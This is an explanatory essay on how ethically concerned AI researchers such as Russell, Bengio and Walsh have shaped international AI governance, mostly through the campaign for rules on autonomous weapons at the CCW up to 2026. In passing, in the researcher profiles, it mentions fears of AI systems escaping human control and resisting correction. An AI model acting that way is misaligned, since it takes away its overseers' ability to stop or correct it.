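# How AI researchers who raise ethical concerns have shaped international AI governance

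## The researchers, the policy bodies and the ways scientists gain influence

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that guide how people build and use AI. Most of it is less than ten years old. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI. The European Union followed with a binding AI Act in 2024, and in February 2026 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts to assess the technology. Ministers and diplomats mostly lacked the technical knowledge to write such texts alone, so they consulted people who had it.

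Some of those people had ethical concerns of their own, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Toby Walsh, Virginia Dignum, Francesca Rossi and Jaan Tallinn, who have pressed governments and international bodies since 2015 to limit or steer AI. It is much harder to show that any of them changed a committee's text or a government's later conduct than to document that they sat on the committee.

### Six people

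Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 1,400 universities use his textbook, according to Chatham House's *Dr Stuart Russell*, and he also works for the UN on earthquake sensors that help police the nuclear-test-ban treaty. His main worry is the problem of "retaining power, forever" over machines more powerful than people, as the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell* puts it. He also wants a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The OECD's profile *Stuart Russell* lists him in its Expert Group on AI Futures.

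Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the UN's *Panel Members* describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist. He fears loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. He also fears that a few companies or governments will gain too much power through AI. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped lead the drafting of an EU code of practice, and co-chairs the new UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. None of the other five sits on that panel.

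Toby Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, with a background in automated reasoning. He campaigns mainly against autonomous weapons. He helped organise researchers' open letters against them and has spoken to diplomats at the UN, mostly as an outside expert and campaigner.

Virginia Dignum is a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. She focuses on who is accountable for an AI system's decisions and whether the people affected can challenge them. She served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the 52-member body that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and later on the UN's advisory body on AI.

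Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on responsible AI and AI governance. IBM Research's page *Francesca Rossi* lists her fields as reasoning with constraints and preferences, collective decision-making and value alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on human values. She was a professor at the University of Padova for 20 years before joining IBM in 2015. She too sat on the EU expert group, and AAAI's page *Francesca Rossi* also lists the Partnership on AI, the World Economic Forum and the Global Partnership on AI among her commitments.

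Jaan Tallinn is an engineer and investor, not an academic. He was a founding engineer of Skype and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, co-founded both that institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He worries most about AI escaping human control and ending or ruining civilisation. He has served on the EU expert group and the UN advisory body, and he funds some of the organisations that warn of the same risk.

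### What they worry about

These six people have at least four different worries, with different remedies. Dignum and, inside a company, Rossi focus on discrimination and accountability. Their typical case is a hiring or lending system that disadvantages some group while nobody has to explain or repair the harm, and the usual remedies are audits, documentation and a right to complain. Walsh and Russell want a treaty on weapons. Bengio worries about concentration of power, for which the remedy is checks on whoever owns the strongest systems, including governments. Russell, Bengio and Tallinn fear losing control of AI, which leads them towards safety testing and sometimes towards limits on development.

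People with different concerns can support the same policy without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Its examples include joint research on how industry captures regulators, why laboratories cut corners, and how to protect public debate from AI systems. The approach seems most promising for measures such as documentation and testing, which address several concerns at once. It offers less to someone who wants a halt to the most capable systems, because people concerned about biased lending software gain little from a halt.

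### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a name for expert networks that shape policy. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

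- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid;
- a policy project, which they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare.

The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. A whole profession does not qualify, because its members share methods but not a political aim. Interest groups and social movements do not qualify either. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In whaling politics, whale biologists formed the epistemic community, and the whaling industry and the environmental lobby were not part of it.

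That criterion is demanding, and parts of AI activism fail it. The campaign against autonomous weapons includes people who object because the weapons would misidentify civilians, and they should reconsider if the weapons prove accurate. But it also includes people who hold that no machine should ever decide to kill, and accuracy would give them no reason to reconsider.

According to the theory, experts gain influence because officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem often do not know what their own country's interest is. A crisis or shock makes these officials look for help, and experts then interpret the problem for them, setting out what causes what, who stands to win or lose, and which options are hopeless. By narrowing the options, experts can shape a decision that formally remains with the politicians. Their influence lasts if they, or people who think like them, take posts in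 ministries and international secretariats, because the institutions then keep acting on their views.

Haas recognised that some officials consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it fails. Even then, he thought, the experts sometimes shift the policy in a direction the officials did not intend. He also accepted that the distribution of power between states limits how far governments follow expert preferences. A study of post-war economic planning in the same special issue found that expert agreement prevailed only in areas removed from political conflict.

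In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) observed that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases, many of them successes, cannot show how often experts try to gain influence and fail.

### The arms-control precedent

The closest historical parallel is nuclear arms control. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) traced its development from a circle of American strategists and scientists to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

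In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling and others concluded more generally that the danger lay in any situation where striking first gave an advantage. If each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, neither had a reason to begin. Missile defences threatened that balance, because a country able to shield its cities might strike first and hope to survive the weakened reply, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. Their reasoning implied that two enemies should agree to leave themselves open to retaliation.

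The idea then had to reach people in government. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the White House formed the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose first members included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. Another member, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study of civil and military defence, which convinced him that no defensive effort, however large, could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. By the later 1960s the American government had adopted the strategists' reasoning as its basis for negotiation.

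Persuading the Soviet government took longer. Soviet and Western scientists discussed such questions at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear danger, and officials debated them in formal talks. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American case against missile defences. Five years later both governments signed a treaty that limited each to two defended sites.

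Two of Adler's findings bear on AI. First, the experts were a national group, and their theory spread because one powerful government chose it and took it into negotiations. Second, the experts were divided into factions that disagreed but had enough common ground to stand together against their rivals, so an expert network can apparently succeed without the full unity that the theory of such networks seems to require.

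Realists, who hold that states act on the balance of power, would reply that by 1972 each superpower could destroy the other and neither had a working shield, so the treaty merely recorded the existing situation. Adler answers that no two nuclear-armed sides had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations of one on experts' theories and models. This seems to explain well why the treaty restricted defences in particular, though it explains the timing less well. Warnings about loss of control over AI also rest largely on argument and models. But arms control needed agreement between two governments that owned the weapons, while AI governance involves many governments and a handful of private companies that own the leading systems.

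### Do AI researchers form such a community?

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied Haas's idea of an epistemic community to AI researchers and assessed their influence against five conditions taken from Cross. Experts are more persuasive when: the issue is uncertain and prominent; they have access to decision-makers and understand them; respected data exist and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions; they step in early, or while the matter is still technical; and they are more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield judged that all five conditions favoured AI researchers at the time, though less clearly on weapons. There was little data on humanitarian harm from systems that armies had yet to deploy, and other scholars doubted that researchers agreed enough about military AI. He expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject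 became more political, but not to disappear. Belfield was part of the network himself, working at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, and his "AI community" includes engineers and campaigners as well as professors, which makes it much broader than Haas's definition.

Citation records give less support to the idea of a single community. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, collected 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited between 2015 and 2023. For each field, they counted how many authors it took to account for 30 per cent of the cited work. In climate modelling, it took 258 people, or 0.62 per cent of the cited authors, and the leading authors formed one dense co-authorship network. In data science and AI, it took 3.5 per cent of the cited authors, and the 300 leading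 authors had no clear collaborative core.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the AI safety community, the part of the field most concerned with catastrophic risk. Ahmed and colleagues described a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, more influence over policy than its size would suggest, and a risk of groupthink. This is compatible with the finding that AI as a whole is a loose field, because the safety community is a compact group within it. Russell, Bengio and Tallinn are close to that group, and Dignum is much less so. Citations also miss much of what these people do, such as phoning a minister or writing a paragraph of a draft.

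The same data may explain why a few researchers keep reappearing. Across all fields, intergovernmental bodies had cited 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015, but the chance rose above 10 per cent when one of the authors already had eight or more cited papers. In climate modelling, Asatani and colleagues paired papers by the most influential authors with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the influential authors' papers and 28.1 per cent of the others'. Asatani and colleagues suggest that close ties to policymakers may explain the gap. Differences in quality could also explain part of it, because the papers were matched only by topic. In either case, researchers who have influenced policy are more likely to do so again, and Bengio's successive roles as chair are consistent with that pattern.

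### Four routes of influence

Belfield's catalogue of activism includes framing issues, talking privately to decision-makers, boycotting and striking. Some of this activism targets employers. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The methods aimed at governments and international bodies fall into four groups.

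Public campaigning puts a subject on the agenda through open letters, press interviews and videos. Researchers campaigned this way against autonomous weapons from 2015, and again in 2023 with letters about the most advanced AI systems. Campaigners need no permission and can ask for whatever they like, but other people draft the text once governments start to negotiate.

Scientists can advise officials, who remain free to ignore the advice. The UN's advisory body on AI worked this way. Chinese and Western AI scientists do this less formally when they meet and agree on statements that they hope their governments will listen to. Scientists need an invitation to take part, and whoever issues the invitations also decides which views are represented.

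Researchers have the most influence over the final wording when they draft the text themselves. Members of the EU expert group wrote its ethics guidelines, Russell took part in the OECD's work on defining an AI system, and Bengio was among the independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Drafters have to compromise with one another, with companies that comment on each draft, and with the officials who approve the final version.

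A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts summarise what is known on a subject for governments, usually without recommending policies. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report and the new UN panel follow its example in different ways. Because assessors do not say what should be done, governments that disagree about policy can accept the same account of the evidence. This restriction is awkward for a scientist who also campaigns, as Bengio does. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) thanks him for his "special role" in connecting AI research with policy.

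### Binding rules, soft law and votes

Researchers' influence also depends on what kind of text a body can adopt and how many governments can block it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and codes that states or firms endorse without a legal duty to follow them. Governments accept soft law more quickly because it commits them to less, and for the same reason they can drop it more easily. Soft law sometimes becomes binding later, when a legislature copies a voluntary definition or principle into a statute, so the wording of a non-binding document may be worth arguing over at length.

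| Forum | What it adopts | Who has to agree | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Protocols on particular weapons | All 128 member states, by consensus | Binds states that ratify |
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions | A majority of states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Generally none for states |
| OECD | Recommendations | All member states, by consensus | None, but a political commitment |
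| European Union | Laws such as the AI Act | A majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments | Binds directly |
| AI summits | Declarations | Each state that chooses to sign | None |

Consensus means that no state objects, so any one state can block a decision. Researchers therefore have to persuade the governments with most to lose, or at least keep them from objecting. For weapons, those are the main military powers. A majority vote removes the veto but cannot make the outvoted states comply. The landmine negotiations illustrate both problems. In 1996 the members of the CCW could agree only on partial restrictions. Canada and like-minded states then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW in 1997. More than 150 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

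### How to judge whether researchers made a difference

Haas described the method for showing expert influence as simple but painstaking: identify the expert group's members and their beliefs, trace what they did and whom they reached, work out which other outcomes were possible, and consider rival explanations. For the AI cases, this means answering four questions.

1. Did the researchers ask for it first?
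2. Does the adopted text carry their wording, or an idea distinctive enough to recognise?
3. Who else was pushing for it?
4. Would it probably have happened anyway?

Dates and drafts can usually settle the first two questions, though texts with matching wording may both have drawn on an earlier document. The third helps avoid crediting scientists with work by diplomats, campaign groups or companies. Nobody can answer the fourth with certainty. Haas recommended comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, but this is difficult for AI because the same few people advise several bodies at once. Asatani and colleagues found that papers by the most policy-influential scientists reach 1.73 times as many intergovernmental organisations as other cited papers do, so there may be no organisation outside their reach to use as a comparison.

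The missile-defence treaty is an example of a fairly strong result. American strategists argued for mutual restraint years before their government proposed it, and the treaty contains their most distinctive idea, a limit on defences. Others were pushing too, including officials worried about the cost and a peace movement that wanted far more than arms control but sometimes supported it. The superpowers might well have reached some agreement without the strategists, but it would have been much less likely to begin by restricting defensive weapons.

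## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

AI researchers' first joint international campaign was for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which others had sought before them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had called for international rules since 2007, and in 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small association of academics. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, in April 2013. That November, the members of the CCW agreed to discuss the subject. At their first informal meeting of experts, in May 2014, five states asked for a ban. Russell and Walsh joined a cause that already had a UN forum and the support of a few governments.

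### Russell in Geneva and the 2015 letter

Russell gave evidence to the second CCW expert meeting in April 2015 and published his case in *Nature* the following month. He argued that the main limits on autonomous weapons were physical, such as range, speed and payload, and that armies could field them within years. By his account, the United States, Britain and Israel, which led in the technology, said they needed no treaty because they already reviewed the legality of new weapons themselves. Germany's delegates said they would not accept a machine alone making life-and-death decisions.

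In July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that Russell and Walsh had helped organise. More than 1,000 people had already signed it. Eventually, more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers and 26,000 others signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They expected these weapons to become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

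The word "offensive" allowed for defensive systems such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. "Meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 had promoted since 2013, had no agreed definition. Many governments could accept it because it did not specify how much control a commander needs over a weapon that may fly for hours after launch.

No leading military power changed its position in response to the letter. In December 2016 the CCW members replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and by then 19 states supported a ban. The letter may have helped, though campaign groups had been lobbying the same delegations for three years. The group consists of government delegations, and outside scientists attend as observers or invited speakers. Its members could discuss and recommend but had no mandate to negotiate.

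In 2016 Russell drafted a letter to President Obama from 40 leading AI researchers and led a delegation to the White House, where it met officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. He and his colleagues later wrote that senior defence officials had dismissed the danger because their experts did not believe in "Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The researchers were worried instead about people using autonomous weapons for mass killing.

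### The founders' letter and "Slaughterbots"

Walsh organised the next letter, which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published in August 2017. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Bengio, who had co-founded Element AI. They asked the CCW members to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons, and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". This request was looser than the ban that many newspapers reported. The founders also complained that the new expert group's first meeting, due to open on the day of the letter's release, had been cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions. The group met in November instead and agreed to continue the following year.

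During that November meeting, campaigners showed diplomats a short film called "Slaughterbots", which Russell and the Future of Life Institute had produced. In the film, a company presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and fire a small explosive charge into the victim's skull. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. The film drew more than two million online views within weeks.

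The film illustrates Russell's central argument, which is about scale. Someone has to fly a remotely piloted drone and decide whom it hits, so attacking ten thousand people separately takes many trained operators. If software finds and attacks the targets, a handful of people can launch as many weapons as they can afford. A few grams of explosive can kill a person at close range, so each weapon can be small and cheap, and its makers need no uranium or other rare material that inspectors could track. Russell concludes that such weapons would in effect be weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would let an attacker select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and leave the city standing.

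Humanitarian campaigners had mostly started by objecting that machines cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Better software would weaken that objection but strengthen Russell's, because a weapon that finds its victims accurately is more useful for a massacre. However, his argument covers fewer weapons, since it applies to small anti-personnel drones made in huge numbers but hardly at all to a munition that targets radar stations.

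Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, published a rebuttal in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that terrorists could attack people with small drones, as Islamic State already had. He rejected the idea of mass destruction, which he thought rested on four unlikely assumptions:

- that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians;
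- that nobody would develop an effective defence, although armies were already working on jamming, and nets or wire can stop a very small drone;
- that governments would fail to keep such weapons away from terrorists;
- that terrorists could coordinate an attack with thousands of them.

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that manufacturers were already developing and selling similar small weapons, that no defence had proved effective against large swarms, and that governments had largely failed to keep Kalashnikovs out of the wrong hands. They said they had made the film because years of briefings and academic debate had failed to get the point across to officials.

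The war in Ukraine has since given each side some support. Russia and Ukraine produce small attack drones in the millions, which suggests that Scharre was too confident about production. But human pilots still steer most of these drones, and the usual targets are soldiers. Both armies also jam radio links and hang nets over roads, as he expected. Jamming makes autonomy more attractive, because a drone that guides itself needs no link. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in widespread use, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). An attack on the scale shown in the film remains hypothetical.

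The two sides were also closer on policy than the exchange suggests. In 2019 Scharre, Russell, Walsh, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and three other researchers proposed a temporary moratorium on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with possible exceptions. Arkin had argued that autonomous weapons might one day spare civilians. The proposed moratorium was much narrower than the ban in the 2015 letter, and it fitted the argument from scale better.

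### The boycott of KAIST and the 2018 pledge

Walsh next tried economic and professional pressure. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading technical university in South Korea, opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Walsh wrote to ask what the centre would do and, by his account, received no answer. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, announced that they would stop working with any part of KAIST until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit the university or host its staff.

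The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on weapons without meaningful human control. The centre would work on projects such as command systems, navigation for unmanned submarines, aircraft training and object tracking. Walsh called off the boycott within days.

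The KAIST boycott was the campaign's quickest success, probably because the signatories were threatening to withdraw their own collaboration. A university that wants an international reputation depends on foreign collaborators in a way that an army does not. But KAIST conceded little beyond a public statement. It kept the centre and the partnership, and nobody outside could check the research. If Shin was right that the university had never planned to develop autonomous weapons, the boycott changed only what it said in public. Object tracking can also be used in an autonomous weapon, even if it was developed for another purpose.

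In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute released a pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. More than 160 organisations, including DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, and they called on governments to pass laws against them. At the CCW expert group's meeting in late August, the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed moving to treaty negotiations. In September the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a ban.

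The 2018 pledge had no inspectors or penalties, and the wider corporate restraint of that period did not last. After staff protests over Project Maven, Google, DeepMind's parent company, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The removal did not formally break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary commitment.

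### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

By 2020 the campaign had held governments' attention for seven years without getting them to negotiate. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer offered an explanation in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). Their paper criticized the campaign, which Sauer supported as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

They compared the campaign with three successful ones, against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and argued that it had copied their methods even though those methods did not suit the issue. Inspectors can count and photograph landmines, and landmine victims could testify. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes through software alone, and a drone with it may look exactly like a drone without it. Campaigners also had few victims of autonomous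 weapons to point to in the 2010s. The major armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, but they expected great advantages from autonomy.

Rosert and Sauer recommended asking states to accept a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force, which would avoid arguments over which machines count as banned weapons. They also wanted campaigners to put more weight on human dignity, the principle that a person's death should not result from an automated calculation. The claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants would no longer hold if the technology improved enough.

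Rosert and Sauer's advice on defining the problem was sound, and other organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had also come to treat autonomy as a function. Diplomats took a similar approach in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, which describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It is less clear that a better message could have overcome the military interest that Rosert and Sauer described. Russell's argument from scale has the same difficulty, because a general may see the ability to launch thousands of weapons with a few staff as a reason to buy them.

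### The UN votes and the expert group

The CCW's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. One stated that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons, but none introduced a new prohibition. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference, one of the CCW's five-yearly meetings, ended without negotiations. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that states had agreed "merely to continue discussions". Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States, and noted that ministers from Austria and New Zealand had called for new international law. Campaigners were bitterly disappointed, according to Fortune (2021), though some people thought the failure might create the best chance in years for effective international restrictions.

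Austria and other states then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The votes below took place in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
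| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW draft, with a view to negotiating later |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations within the CCW |

The full Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Support has stayed roughly level since, while the requests have become more demanding. The most important change was that the United States, which voted for the 2023 text, voted no in October 2026, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, links American policy to President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy, with its promise of dominance in autonomous weapons, and to a January 2026 Pentagon plan to adopt AI faster.

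Opponents also disliked the change of forum. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 debate, one delegation accused the sponsors of undermining the CCW's expert group, which it called "the only and best forum". But the sponsors never took the matter away from the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that governments used the 2025 resolution to urge CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation".

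That draft came from a mandate agreed in 2023. According to the United Nations (2025) report on the CCW's annual meeting, the expert group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore write possible contents for an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised the draft from session to session.

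The CCW's annual meetings made little progress. The three-day meeting in November 2024 ended without notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). Russia had refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other states restricted observers, so the delegates met informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Such restrictions matter for researchers such as Walsh and Russell, who can attend only by invitation or as observers. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

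Support for the draft itself grew faster. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states when it called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, so slightly more than half of the convention's members had said they were ready to negotiate.

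The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates (United Nations, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister welcomed this as an important step, while campaigners accused leading countries of stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian delegates had used the session to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. His accounts of the final weeks are the most detailed, and they appear in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

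### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what came next. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. A protocol is the CCW's usual form of binding agreement, and this would have been its sixth.

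Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes his plan for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a protocol at the end. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and said in advance that a mandate with no specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

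Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes another dispute over observers' rights on the first day of the conference, and Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda. By midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is far fewer than the 163 that voted for the October resolution in New York, partly because the resolution referred only to "an instrument", so a government could vote for it without committing itself to binding law.

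Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the text changed during the last three days:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part stood in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed |
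| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Delegates would mainly specify and codify existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption in favour of a treaty disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The instrument's legal force was now open |
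| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that were cut in the last step, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any kind of negotiations. The talks were closed, so this account relies on what delegates told Løvold. Other reports are broadly consistent with it. On Friday evening, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) listed Russia among the countries slowing the talks and reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

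The United States also opposed a treaty mandate. It preferred voluntary norms, according to the legal news service Jurist, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. The treaty's supporters answered that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

Under the adopted text, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded, ABC News reported, that one could call the glass half full or half empty. The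 ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The Swiss view has some merit. Since 2023 the group had been allowed to formulate only "elements of an instrument", and it can now write the instrument itself. But the legal form is as open as before, and any state can still block the result. The pro-treaty states could also have blocked this mandate, but they accepted terms very close to those Stop Killer Robots had urged them to reject.

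### How much the researchers changed

CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, before the famous letters, so the letters did not put the subject on the UN's agenda. Sharkey and his colleagues, along with Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups, have a better claim to having done that. Russell, Walsh and the later signatories added attention and technical authority. Russell and his co-authors counted more than 2,000 media articles about the 2015 letter. After so many leading researchers had signed, diplomats could no longer easily dismiss the weapons as science fiction.

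The effect on public opinion is harder to establish. In international surveys by the polling company Ipsos, opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was 56 per cent in early 2017, before "Slaughterbots", and 61 per cent in both late 2018 and two years later. The set of countries changed between surveys, so the rise may not reflect a change in opinion. A 2026 survey found 94 per cent support in Britain for a treaty to control AI weapons, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, commissioned it.

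The researchers left few recognisable traces in the diplomatic texts. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36. The argument from scale is the idea most distinctively associated with Russell, but neither the seven-state proposal nor the final mandate limits cheap anti-personnel weapons or the number that one person may launch. The seven states proposed no specific prohibitions, leaving those for the negotiations. Without the researchers, there would probably still have been an expert group in Geneva and a majority in New York, with less press coverage of both.

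The failure to get binding law fits Haas's view that experts matter most when officials are unsure of their country's interest. American and Russian officials had weapons programmes and their own military advisers, and they were set on keeping the freedom to develop the technology. No leading military power has adopted Russell's argument as the American government once adopted the strategists' case against missile defences. Austria and Brazil can contribute votes and keep pressing for binding law, but they cannot promise the United States or Russia that a rival will also hold back.

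### Outside the CCW

Campaigners now want to leave the consensus forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark urges states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to seek rules elsewhere. The General Assembly is the obvious candidate. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, also points to regional statements from Latin America and Africa. A group of states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as Canada and others did over landmines.

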